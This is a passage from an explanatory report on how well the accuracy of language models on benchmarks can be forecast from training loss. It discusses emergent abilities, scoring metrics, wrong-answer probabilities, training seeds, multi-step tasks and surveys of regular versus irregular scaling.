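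They did this at each stage of calculating the score. The evaluator converts the log-probability of the correct answer into an ordinary probability, then divides it by the total probability of all the answers offered. The question counts as correct if the correct answer has the largest share.

On ARC-Challenge, about 90 percent of the questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75 at the first stage. Converting log-probabilities into probabilities did not change the correlations, because they were rank correlations and the conversion preserves order. Dividing by the total for all the answers left only about 40 percent of the questions above 0.75. Scoring each question as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

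The last drop is partly arithmetic. A question's accuracy is either 0 or 1, so it can't rise steadily with compute even if the question has a clean threshold. If a share p of a large group of models is above the threshold, the rank correlation is √(3p(1 − p)), which is above 0.75 only when between a quarter and three quarters of the models answer correctly. A question that every model gets right has no correlation with compute, though its result is easy to predict. The drop from 90 to 40 percent is stronger evidence that something other than scale affects the score, because an answer's share of the probability can take any value between 0 and 1.

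### Equal loss, different accuracy

The division makes the result depend on the probabilities of the wrong answers too. Suppose a question has two answers, and two models both give the correct one a probability of 10 percent. Most of the remaining probability goes to text that isn't among the answers. The first model gives the wrong answer 5 percent and gets the question right, while the second gives it 15 percent and gets the question wrong, even though both have the same loss on the correct answer, 3.3 bits.

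A model can choose a wrong answer even when it assigns the correct one a high probability. In an example from Schaeffer and colleagues, the correct answer to a four-option question has a probability of 40 percent. The model gets the question right if the other 60 percent is divided evenly among the wrong answers, but not if one of them has all of it.

Such differences don't necessarily cancel over thousands of questions. A model's margin on a question is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. If the margins on a benchmark follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 nat, a model with an average margin of 0.5 nats scores 69 percent, and a model with an average margin of 0.2 nats scores 58 percent. The two could have the same task loss, since task loss depends only on the log-probability of the correct answer. Adding questions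 would make the estimate of the 11-point difference more precise but wouldn't reduce the difference itself.

Within a single model family, the problem is usually smaller. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases, although the probability of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct one. A fitted curve can account for the average relation. Bhagia and colleagues' sigmoids matched their ladder models' accuracy with an average relative error of 0.4 to 2.6 percent, depending on the benchmark. The forecast goes wrong when the target model doesn't follow the relation that held for the ladder models.

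OpenBookQA may be an example. The loss forecast for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model was off by only 1.3 percent, but the accuracy forecast missed by 5.2 points. About 4 of those points remained when Bhagia and colleagues put the model's measured loss into the curve, so a perfect loss forecast would have removed little of the error. The test set has 500 questions, so chance could account for some of the error. However, the curve based on task cross-entropy, which includes the wrong answers, worked particularly well on OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge, two benchmarks where the curve based on task loss did badly. This suggests that the wrong answers caused much of the error.

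Including the wrong answers doesn't necessarily improve the whole forecast. Given the target models' measured losses, task cross-entropy predicted accuracy with an average relative error of 2.75 percent, compared with 3.6 percent for task loss. But task cross-entropy was hard to forecast accurately, and the full forecasts based on it missed by about 5 points on average, compared with 4 for those based on task loss. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong answer on each question separately, but leave open whether such trends can be extrapolated, given how widely the probabilities vary.

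### Accuracy that stays at chance

Some benchmarks give no signal until a model is fairly strong. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. According to the paper, extrapolating from the smaller models is not enough to predict such an ability.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for the same pattern using pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight, accuracy improved from the start. On MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, regardless of model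 size. They suggest that these four benchmarks are harder, though this alone doesn't explain why all four began to improve at the same loss.

After that point, accuracy climbed gradually, so the curve wasn't necessarily steep. Forecasting is difficult because the curve is flat before that point. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks. A ladder made of those models would have shown no sign of the later improvement. Other developers can't simply watch for a loss of 2.2 either, because that value depends on the tokenizer and the training text.

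### Whether the metric creates the jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that sudden jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets all n tokens right with probability

accuracy ≈ pⁿ

As the chance of getting each digit right rises from 60 to 90 percent, the chance of getting a five-digit answer entirely right rises from 8 to 59 percent. The average number of wrong digits falls much more steadily, from 2 to 0.5.

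"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four models from the GPT-3 family on arithmetic problems. Accuracy appeared to jump with model size, but a score that gave credit for each correct digit improved smoothly. With more test problems, even the smallest models performed above chance. The paper also found that over 92 percent of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, involved one of two all-or-nothing scores, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match.

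Du and colleagues replied by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct choice began to improve at the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score had improved a little before then, but it was still no better than the 0.75 a model would get by giving all four options equal probability. The jump in accuracy therefore didn't depend on all-or-nothing scoring.

Smooth measures have also drawn objections. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) points out that credit for individual digits ignores what the digits mean. If the right answer is 21, then 22 and 11 each have one digit off by one, although 22 is much closer. Some tasks also have real limits, such as the retrieval problem in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024), which a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers.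 *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, finds that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others.

Even where the 2023 argument is right, it doesn't give the developer an accuracy forecast. A smooth measure may be easier to extrapolate, but the developer still has to convert it into accuracy, and that conversion is steep. The later study of five model families also found that the Brier score, one of the smooth measures recommended in 2023, did little to restore the correlation with compute, because it too depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong answers.

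### Easy and hard questions moving in opposite directions

A flat average can hide changes on individual questions. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks by difficulty and plotted the results of 56 models against training compute. On hard questions, performance first got worse with scale and then improved. On easy questions, it improved, got worse, and then improved steadily. At small scale, the two trends roughly canceled, so the average hardly moved. The average began to rise quickly at about the point where performance on the easy questions began improving again.

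One hard MMLU question asks where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Smaller models gave an average probability of 29 percent to the option that would be right without the negation, and 18 percent to the correct one. Wu and Lo suggest that models first learn the easier task of answering as if the negation weren't there, which makes them worse on this question until they learn to account for it. If so, the question has no single loss threshold, and the probability of a specific wrong answer rises at first as the loss falls.

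The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions may exaggerate the pattern. They measured difficulty by the average score of the models below the point of rapid improvement, then plotted the scores of those same models. The larger models in this group probably give more extreme probabilities, so they more strongly influence which questions count as easy or hard. This would make performance appear to improve with scale on easy questions and worsen on hard ones, even if the difference were partly chance. This sorting effect wouldn't explain why performance on the easy questions declined before the rapid improvement began.

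Wu and Lo used the pattern to make forecasts. They fitted separate curves to the easiest and hardest thirds of the questions, averaged them, and converted the result into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise using only models below it, while a sigmoid fitted to the same models did not. But they located the start of the rise by eye from the stronger models' results, and chose curve shapes to suit patterns they had already seen. A developer whose models were all below the rise would have neither advantage. Wu and Lo also caution that other benchmarks with sudden improvement may not show the same opposing trends.

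### Learning the answer format

The jump in accuracy is especially clear in the lettered multiple-choice format. Bhagia and colleagues tracked two OLMo 2 models in this format during training and found that accuracy stayed at chance at first, then rose rapidly, and then grew slowly. The rapid rise came at about 70,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20,000 for the 13-billion-parameter one. Each model's rise came at almost the same time on every benchmark.

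The two runs look more alike when measured in compute. The larger model used twice as many tokens per step, so the rise came after about 290 billion tokens (1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs) for the smaller model and 170 billion (1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs) for the larger. The 7-billion-parameter model that Gu and colleagues tested rose above chance at about 400 billion tokens, or 1.7 × 10^22 FLOPs. Three runs are too few to establish a rule, but they show why the ladder did not help with this format. Its largest run used 2 × 10^21 FLOPs, about a sixth of what the OLMo 2 models needed.

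Accuracy rose on all the benchmarks at the same time, so the models were probably learning to match answers to letters rather than acquiring knowledge of every subject at once. Until a model has this skill, knowing the answer to a question doesn't help. Once the model learns it, accuracy jumps to the share of questions whose answers it already knows, and afterward rises only as the model learns more. Questions of very different difficulty can therefore produce a steep curve if they all depend on the same skill.

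A sigmoid couldn't describe the full curve, so Bhagia and colleagues fitted one to only the checkpoints after the jump for each model. The resulting forecasts were within 0.4 points of both models' final MMLU accuracy. But those checkpoints weren't available until the smaller model had used about half of its training compute and the larger one a quarter. The two models also needed separate curves because their accuracy differed at the same task loss.

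### Two outcomes from the same recipe

Near a jump, whether a training run succeeds can depend on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers on addition problems and tested them on longer ones, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the longer problems and a group that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model of each size could see either a sudden jump or a smooth trend, depending on the seeds.

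They ran a similar experiment on MMLU with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the final layers with random values, then trained each model further on a mix of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 seeds. When MMLU made up 5 percent of the mix, most runs of the smaller model scored close to zero because they didn't give a valid answer. At 10 percent, some runs still scored near zero, while others reached 25 percent accuracy or more. Above 20 percent, all of them scored around chance or better. The larger model consistently scored around chance or better at 10 percent, but its runs split in the same way when the mix contained fewer MMLU questions.

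All-or-nothing scoring didn't cause the split. At 10 percent, the distribution of the smaller models' losses on the MMLU answers also had more than one peak (a statistical test rejected a single peak, p < 0.001), while the distribution of their training losses had only one. The two-peaked forecasts derived earlier came from uncertainty about the loss on a steep curve, but here a developer could know the general loss exactly and still not know which group a run would join. A useful forecast would give the probability that a run succeeds and its expected score if it does.

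These results don't show how often this happens in large training runs. The addition models were tiny, and the MMLU experiment damaged finished models and then gave them little material for relearning the format. The split disappeared in both Qwen models once the mix contained enough MMLU questions, so the uncertainty may occur only in a fairly narrow range of conditions around each jump. But developers would most want a forecast in that range, and training dozens of large models to measure the odds would cost too much.

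### Tasks with many steps

The formula for multi-token answers also applies to long tasks in which every step must succeed. If each step fails independently with the same probability, the success rates are as follows.

| Failure rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

To have the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, a model needs a failure rate per step about ten times lower. A model that is reliable on short tasks can therefore fail almost every long one, and its score on the long tasks doesn't show how close it is to succeeding.

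An error of a fixed size in the forecast failure rate per step changes the forecast success rate more on longer tasks. If the true failure rate is 0.2 percent and the forecast is 0.1 percent, the forecast success rate is too high by 1 point for a 10-step task and by 23 points for a 1,000-step task. A relative error has the same effect at any length if the true success rate is the same. If the forecast failure rate is 10 percent too high in relative terms, a true success rate of 37 percent becomes a forecast of 33 percent, for 100 steps or for 1,000. Errors in a loss forecast may well be of a fixed size, since most of a model's loss on ordinary text is unrelated to failing at a task.

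The independence assumption is a serious weakness, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that it isn't true even for the digits of a sum. If half the tasks have a failure rate of 0.1 percent per step and the other half 1.9 percent, the average is still 1 percent, but the success rate over 100 steps is 53 percent instead of 37 percent. A model that notices and corrects its mistakes would also do better than the formula predicts. A model that builds on an early mistake might do worse on later steps, but this wouldn't lower its score under all-or-nothing scoring, because it has already failed the task.

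Results on separate questions can help estimate how often a model fails at a typical step, and may identify a skill it lacks entirely. They can't show whether failures cluster in certain tasks or how often the model recovers from them, because each question ends with a single answer. The arithmetic experiments that support the formula involved answers of no more than five digits, so they are weak evidence for predicting success over hundreds of steps. A developer would have to measure clustering and recovery on complete tasks of increasing length.

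## Surveys of how regularly benchmarks scale

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that only 18 of 46 benchmark tasks showed a regular rise in accuracy as loss fell. This is a good reason to check for a trend before forecasting from small models. It is weaker evidence about frontier models, because no model in the survey had more than 6.9 billion parameters, and on some tasks, such as MMLU, the models scored close to chance. Two studies from 2026 report that models trained on the same text follow a single curve on each task, although one found that the curve doesn't always rise steadily.

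### An accurate average over uncertain tasks

The survey reused results that Gadre and colleagues had published for their 104 models. They had tested the models on 46 tasks from LLM Foundry, a package of evaluation software, and had proposed a law for converting pretraining loss into an error rate:

Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL)

Err is the share of answers the model gets wrong, and ε is the error rate at very high loss. The constants k and γ come from the fit, and this k is not the steepness of a sigmoid. Since accuracy is 1 minus the error rate, the law gives accuracy as a floor of 1 − ε plus a term that grows exponentially as the loss falls. A small error ΔL in the loss therefore moves the accuracy forecast by about

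|ΔAcc| ≈ γ·(accuracy − floor)·|ΔL|

Under this law, the accuracy forecast becomes more sensitive to errors in the loss as the model improves. Suppose γ is 2 and the loss is 2.5 nats. A 1 percent error in the loss then moves the accuracy forecast by half a point for a model 10 points above the floor, and by 2 points for a model 40 points above it.

Gadre and colleagues forecast the average error over 17 of the 46 tasks. They kept a task only if at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 or more points above chance on it. The 17 include ARC-Easy, PIQA, CommonsenseQA, five tasks from BIG-Bench, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and CoQA (questions asked in a conversation about a text). HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short passage, counts twice, once with no worked examples in the prompt and once with ten.

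They fitted the law to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and forecast the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took about 20 times as much compute as the six together. For the model trained on RedPajama, the forecast missed the average error rate by 0.05 percent in relative terms. A match that close must be partly luck, because the same method missed by 2.94 percent for the model trained on RefinedWeb, and by 3.6 percent for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens of RedPajama.

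Single tasks were much harder to predict than the 17-task average. The table gives the prediction errors for the 6.9-billion-parameter models, relative to the true error rate. In LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage. OpenBookQA isn't one of the 17 tasks.

| Training text | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.14% |
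| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.94% |

If a model got 30 percent of the HellaSwag questions wrong, a relative error of 80 percent would be 24 points, too large for the forecast to be useful. Yet HellaSwag accuracy follows a regular curve, which Bhagia and colleagues fitted with a sigmoid, the steepest of their eight. Such a task can still be hard to forecast if the ladder models reach only the lower part of the curve.

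The forecast of the average also depended heavily on one model. When Gadre and colleagues left the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit from loss to error rate, the forecast's relative error for the RedPajama model rose from 0.05 to 10.64 percent. Their loss forecast had never used that model, so its error stayed at 0.7 percent, and the whole increase came from converting loss to error rate. This is unusually direct evidence that a good loss forecast doesn't guarantee a good accuracy forecast, and that the conversion needs larger models than the loss forecast does.

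### Eighteen regular tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho plotted accuracy against loss for each of the 46 tasks, including the 29 that had been left out of the average, and sorted the tasks into six classes. They call the regular class "predictable" and the sudden class "breakthrough".

| Class | Accuracy as the loss falls | Consequence for a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Rises, with little scatter | The forecaster can extend the trend |
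| Inverse | Falls | A curve that assumes improvement has the wrong direction |
| Nonmonotonic | Rises in some places and falls in others | The forecast depends on where the ladder ends |
| Noisy | Rises, with wide scatter | The direction is right but the error is large |
| Trendless | Stays flat, or scatters too much to show a direction | The ladder gives no sign of later improvement |
| Sudden | Stays flat, rises abruptly, then levels off | A ladder that ends before the rise predicts no improvement |

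Eighteen tasks were regular, and the other 28 fell into the five irregular classes. CommonsenseQA, for example, was nonmonotonic. It is one of Gadre and colleagues' 17 tasks, so beating chance by 10 points at small scale didn't guarantee a regular trend. The single MMLU question about heat and the second law of thermodynamics was also nonmonotonic, since models got worse on it before they got better. The OLMo 2 models' lettered multiple-choice scores would count as sudden, because they stayed at chance and then jumped.

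Lourie, Hu and Cho fitted Gadre and colleagues' exponential to every task and reported R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the curve accounts for, but they sorted the tasks into classes without using R² or any other numerical cutoff. They wanted conclusions that didn't depend on one formula, and they argue that researchers could disagree about a formal criterion as easily as about particular examples. This is reasonable for an overview, but it makes the count of 18 a matter of judgment, and another group might well move a few tasks between "regular" and "noisy".

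The inverse and nonmonotonic tasks are a more basic problem than the noisy ones. When k and γ are positive, the exponential can only rise as the loss falls, so it can't fit a decline. A more flexible formula could describe the decline after the fact, but it wouldn't help a forecaster whose ladder ends before the curve turns. Lourie, Hu and Cho call such a turning point a structural break, a term from econometrics for a point beyond which the function that described one part of a curve no longer describes the next.

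The survey sorted trends among existing models but didn't test whether the smaller models' results could have predicted those of the larger ones. Forecasts may therefore still be poor for some of the 18 regular tasks.

### The text used to measure the loss

A forecaster who uses pretraining loss has to choose a text to measure it on. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that this choice can reverse which training corpus looks better. They measured the losses of the models trained on C4 and the models trained on RedPajama, using web text from C4 and code in 100 programming languages.

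On HellaSwag, the C4 and RedPajama models followed the same curve when loss was measured on web text. When loss was measured on code, the curves separated, and C4 appeared to be a much better training corpus. On CoQA, the RedPajama models scored higher at equal web-text loss, but the C4 models scored higher at equal code loss.

A horizontal shift of one curve would explain both results. RedPajama contains program code, while C4 is filtered English web text, so a model trained on C4 probably has a higher loss on code than a RedPajama model that is equally good at English. Suppose the difference is always 0.5 nats. Plotting accuracy against code loss then moves the whole C4 curve 0.5 nats toward higher losses, without changing any model's accuracy. At any given code loss, the C4 model is now better at English, so it scores higher on questions in English. This separates the two HellaSwag curves,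 which had coincided, and puts C4 ahead on CoQA, where RedPajama had led.

Accuracy may still be predictable despite the reversal. A developer who trains the ladder and the target on the same corpus could use either text, if they can forecast the loss on it. But a curve from one corpus can give the wrong accuracy for a model trained on another. If accuracy rises by 20 points for each nat that loss falls, a shift of 0.5 nats between the curves causes an error of 10 points even when the loss forecast is perfect. Lourie, Hu and Cho conclude that developers can't compare data mixes by their validation losses, or by accuracy forecasts made from those losses.

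### The same task in two laboratories

Lourie, Hu and Cho checked whether a task keeps its pattern when another group trains and tests the models. They used models from Ai2's DataDecide project, which shares 10 tasks with Gadre and colleagues' study. Their sample was 200 checkpoints, from models of five sizes (20 million to 1 billion parameters) trained on five corpora and saved at eight stages of training. They measured every checkpoint's loss on C4 text, so both sets of results had the same horizontal axis.

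They show three tasks on which the pattern differed between Gadre and colleagues' results and DataDecide's. Accuracy on MMLU rose in both, but the shape of the trend and the amount of scatter were very different. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. BoolQ had a visible trend in Gadre and colleagues' results but appeared trendless in DataDecide's.

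The two laboratories gave their models somewhat different tests. LLM Foundry offers fewer answer options on CommonsenseQA than OLMES, the standard that DataDecide follows, so the chance level differs. The number of worked examples in the prompt depends on the task in LLM Foundry, while OLMES always uses five selected ones. The tests also differ in how they word the prompts and in whether they list the options with letters or score each answer separately. The models differ in architecture as well. Bhagia and colleagues also found a usable curve for CommonsenseQA, but they used the same evaluation standard as DataDecide, so this isn't fully independent confirmation. The irregular pattern may come more from LLM Foundry's version of the test than from the underlying skill.

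BoolQ has a different explanation. Lourie, Hu and Cho attribute its missing trend to the narrow range of losses that the DataDecide models cover. Range matters because a trend is visible only if it changes accuracy by more than the scatter does. If accuracy changes by b points per nat, the losses have a standard deviation of σ_L, and the scatter around the trend has a standard deviation of σ_e, then

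R² = b²σ_L² / (b²σ_L² + σ_e²)

If accuracy on a task rises by 20 points for each nat that loss falls, with a scatter of 3 points, R² still depends on how widely the losses are spread. When the losses have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, R² is 0.92 and the trend looks regular. When they have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, R² is 0.31 and the same task looks noisy or trendless.

An error in a benchmark can also make scaling look irregular. LLM Foundry's version of Social IQa marked wrong answers as correct until its developers fixed it in a later release, and Gadre and colleagues used the faulty release for at least some of their experiments. Lourie, Hu and Cho therefore left the benchmark out of their analysis. With a faulty answer key, a model that learns the right answers can lose points, so accuracy might seem to fall or show no trend with scale even when the models are improving at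 the task. Bhagia and colleagues used a different version of the test and fitted its results with an ordinary sigmoid.

These cases make it hard to call a benchmark regular or irregular without naming the models and the test procedure. They also make the 39 percent figure weaker evidence about the tasks themselves, because at least some of the classifications would change if another laboratory ran the tests.

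### Tasks that were too hard for the models

If the 46 tasks were a random sample of benchmarks, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 39 percent that scale regularly would run from 26 to 54 percent. The true uncertainty is larger because the tasks overlap and were not chosen at random.

More seriously, many of the tasks may have been too hard for the models. By the usual estimate of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, only five of Gadre and colleagues' 104 models were trained with more than 10^21 FLOPs. Marin's Delphi models score near chance below that level. The most compute used for any of the 104 was about 7.6 × 10^21 FLOPs, less than the 1.2 × 10^22 at which the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model began to answer lettered multiple-choice questions better than chance. Gadre and colleagues describe their models' MMLU results as close to random.

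When models score near chance, a benchmark with few questions can hide a real trend. With 100 four-option questions, the standard error of a score near 25 percent is 4.3 points. If true accuracy rose from 25 percent for the weakest model tested to 30 percent for the strongest, that noise could easily obscure the improvement. Testing stronger models might then show that accuracy rises regularly.

The published totals put limits on how much of the irregularity this could explain. Gadre and colleagues' filter removed 29 tasks on which no 154-million-parameter model had beaten chance by 10 points, leaving 17. At least one of the 17, CommonsenseQA, is irregular, so at most 16 of them are regular, and at least two of the 29 must be regular. At that extreme, 94 percent of the tasks with an early signal would be regular, compared with only 7 percent of the others, and the 39 percent would mainly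 reflect how many hard tasks LLM Foundry happens to contain. At the other extreme, regular tasks would be equally common in both groups, and an early signal would not help identify them.

The first extreme seems closer to the truth, since accuracy on a task can't rise regularly while every model is guessing. But that doesn't help a forecaster whose ladder stays at chance.

### A standard that counts sigmoids as irregular

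The survey's standard for a regular trend is roughly a straight line. In the best case that Lourie, Hu and Cho describe, some transformation of accuracy is linear in some transformation of the loss. Gadre and colleagues' law qualifies, because accuracy is a straight line when plotted against exp(−γL). A sigmoid seen only in part does not qualify, because its flat lower end gives little warning of the rise. In the sudden class, accuracy stays flat, rises and levels off, as it does on a steep sigmoid. In an earlier version of the paper, Lourie, Hu and Cho said that a sigmoid fits these same tasks better.

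When a sigmoid has completed a share s of its climb, the exponential that matches its lower end has completed s/(1 − s). The two are nearly the same when the sigmoid is a tenth of the way up, where the exponential is at 11 percent. But the exponential is halfway up when the sigmoid is a third of the way, and it reaches the ceiling when the sigmoid is halfway. A benchmark that follows a sigmoid will therefore depart from Gadre and colleagues' law once the models are well into the climb.

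Meta, Bhagia and colleagues, and others who make two-step forecasts use sigmoids for this reason, and Apple's researchers got close fits with logistic curves on 12 benchmarks. Some of the tasks with sudden improvements would count as regular if the test were whether a sigmoid fits, so 39 percent is probably too low an estimate of the share of tasks that a simple curve can describe. It is a fairer estimate of the share that a forecaster could extrapolate from the models in the survey, since a forecaster can't locate a sudden rise using only models too small to show it.

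A sigmoid that rises as loss falls never turns back down, so no choice of sigmoid would make an inverse or nonmonotonic task regular. The survey's objection is strongest for these tasks. If accuracy still declines with a correct answer key and enough test questions, the forecaster needs to explain the decline before extrapolating. One possible explanation is that the model's probabilities for the wrong answers also change. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a forecaster must predict those probabilities too.

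### From the survey to a frontier forecast

The survey gives a developer with a ladder of small models good reason to be cautious. The corpora, tasks and validation texts were all in common use, and irregular trends were easy to find. A developer who picked one of the 46 tasks at random and assumed a regular trend would have been wrong about three times in five. Lourie, Hu and Cho advise investigators to plot the data and check how the errors of the fit are distributed, so that they establish a regular trend for each task in their own setup before relying on it.

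The survey doesn't establish that most benchmarks are unpredictable for frontier developers, who work with far more compute. The largest ladder run that Meta used to forecast Llama 3's accuracy took 10^22 FLOPs, more than any model in the survey, and the 405-billion-parameter target took about 5,000 times as much as the survey's most compute-intensive model. Meta's ladder reached 16 billion parameters, and a task that looks flat or noisy up to 7 billion could have a clear trend over that larger range. Developers can also forecast only the benchmarks that show a trend.

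On the other hand, many of the 46 tasks are short and fairly easy, such as yes-or-no questions, while frontier developers forecast accuracy on harder tests. On tasks with many steps, the flat part of the curve may extend to a much larger scale. The survey can't show whether the share of regular tasks on a frontier developer's list is higher or lower than 39 percent.

Lourie, Hu and Cho describe their finding as one about current practice. They compare it to training neural networks, which was difficult at first but became routine as researchers learned how to set the networks up. They also caution that they may have missed biases shared by the two projects whose results they used.

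### Choices in the fitting

Before the survey, some researchers considered it settled that benchmark performance is predictable. *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models* (2024) lists a 2024 study by Owen and Finnveden's blog post among the work that had demonstrated this, and proposes forecasts that draw on similarities between models and between tasks. The disagreement with the survey is partly about what has to be predictable. Gadre and colleagues' results support both views, since they could easily forecast the average over 17 tasks but not HellaSwag.

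*(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws* (2025), by Margaret Li, Sneha Kudugunta and Luke Zettlemoyer, reviews how researchers fit scaling laws. Lourie, Hu and Cho report that the review found the laws generally hard to reproduce and sensitive to the formula, the training setup, the data collected and the fitting algorithm. In a later summary, Lourie and colleagues add that the review found that laws fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable.

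*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* fitted a version of Hoffmann and colleagues' power law to the losses of 356 training runs. With every run included, the exponent on training data was 0.30. Dropping the 15 runs that fitted worst (4 percent of the total), all from models with 14 or 30 million parameters, raised it to 0.44. A forecaster using the first exponent would expect ten times as much data to halve the data term of the loss, while one using the second would expect a cut of almost two thirds.

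Fitting a loss-to-accuracy curve involves the same choices, and the 46 tasks show their effects. Some tasks whose accuracy changes suddenly could count as regular if the fit used a sigmoid instead of an exponential. BoolQ's trend became visible over a wider range of losses, and CommonsenseQA followed a clean curve on a different version of the test.

Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for the irregular tasks. Gadre and colleagues tuned their small models at 20 training tokens per parameter and reused the settings at other ratios, so some of the 104 models probably had higher losses than necessary. But if models with the same loss have the same accuracy, bad tuning would move a model along the loss-to-accuracy curve without changing the curve. It would therefore distort only the forecast of the loss.

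### The replies of 2026

Two later studies are more hopeful that models with the same loss have the same accuracy. Lourie and Cho themselves wrote one of them, *Small-Scale Experiments*, with two researchers at Meta. In an appendix, they report that a curve relates loss to capability for every task they tried, as long as the training corpus is fixed. Models of different sizes, trained for different lengths of time and even with randomly chosen architectures, fell along a common curve. Its shape varied widely from task to task and wasn't always predictable or even monotonic.

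This is consistent with the survey's conclusion. Loss determined accuracy on all the tasks Lourie and colleagues studied, but the curve didn't always have a shape that a forecaster could extend. They use the link between loss and accuracy to compare designs. If two architectures follow the same curve, the one that reaches a given loss with less compute also reaches the corresponding accuracy with less compute, even if nobody can predict that accuracy.

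The test of that link was not very demanding. Lourie and colleagues used six multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, BoolQ, MMLU, OpenBookQA and PIQA) and models with 4 million to 268 million parameters. Their largest models trained on roughly 32 tokens per parameter, or about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOPs, a seventieth of the level at which Marin's models begin to rise above chance. Models that are all guessing will have the same accuracy whatever their loss, so a common curve is informative only on tasks where the small models have learned something. Lourie and colleagues recognize this when they compare architectures, recommending tasks that show a signal at small scale, such as ARC-Easy.

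*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* reports the more favorable results. Its models had 14 million to 600 million parameters and trained on up to 30 billion tokens of fresh text, plus repeated or paraphrased copies. As described earlier, the average accuracy on five benchmarks followed one curve. The runs also followed a single curve on each benchmark separately (LAMBADA, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, and the reading tests RACE and SQuAD), and each curve moved in one direction as the loss fell, so the average was not hiding tasks that lacked this pattern.

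The paraphrased runs make this result somewhat stronger than one from a completely fixed corpus. The researchers had a small model rewrite the documents as questions, mathematics problems, lists of frequently asked questions, and tables. Training on text in question form might have helped a model answer benchmark questions without lowering its loss on ordinary documents to the same extent. Its results would then have been above the curve, but they weren't noticeably above it.

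All five tasks were regular, compared with 18 of the survey's 46. Five tasks drawn at random from the survey would all be regular less than 1 percent of the time, but the researchers didn't choose theirs at random. They set aside benchmarks on which small models score near chance, including GSM8K, TriviaQA and HumanEval, and for those measured the loss on the correct answer instead of accuracy. Those benchmarks also gave single curves, but the curves relate one loss to another and don't convert loss to accuracy. This contrast supports the view that much of the survey's irregularity comes from tasks the models could hardly do.

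| Study | Largest model | Tasks | How the researchers chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadre and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | 17, averaged | A 154-million-parameter model beat chance by 10 points | Average forecast to within 1 point for the RedPajama model |
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | 6.9 billion | 46 | All that Gadre and colleagues had tested | 18 regular, 28 irregular |
| Lourie and colleagues (2026) | 268 million | 6 | Multiple choice | One curve per task, not always monotonic |
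| *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* | 600 million | 5 | Near-chance tasks scored by loss instead | One monotonic curve per task |

The results in the table are compatible once you account for the choice of tasks. Scaling looks more regular when researchers limit themselves to tasks that small models can partly do, and when they look at averages. The 2026 studies also used much smaller models than the survey did, so neither can show whether the survey's 28 irregular tasks become regular at larger scale.

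Even when a single curve relates loss to accuracy, the accuracy forecast still depends on forecasting the loss correctly. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* fitted its law to models with 14 and 30 million parameters and forecast the losses of models 2 to 20 times as large, with a typical error of about 8 percent. At a loss of 3 nats, that error is 0.24 nats, which changes the predicted accuracy by about 5 points if accuracy rises 20 points for each nat the loss falls.

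The results of both studies also depend on the training text staying much the same, and Lourie and colleagues limit their advice to developers who are improving a model on fixed data.

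## Methods that narrow or report the uncertainty

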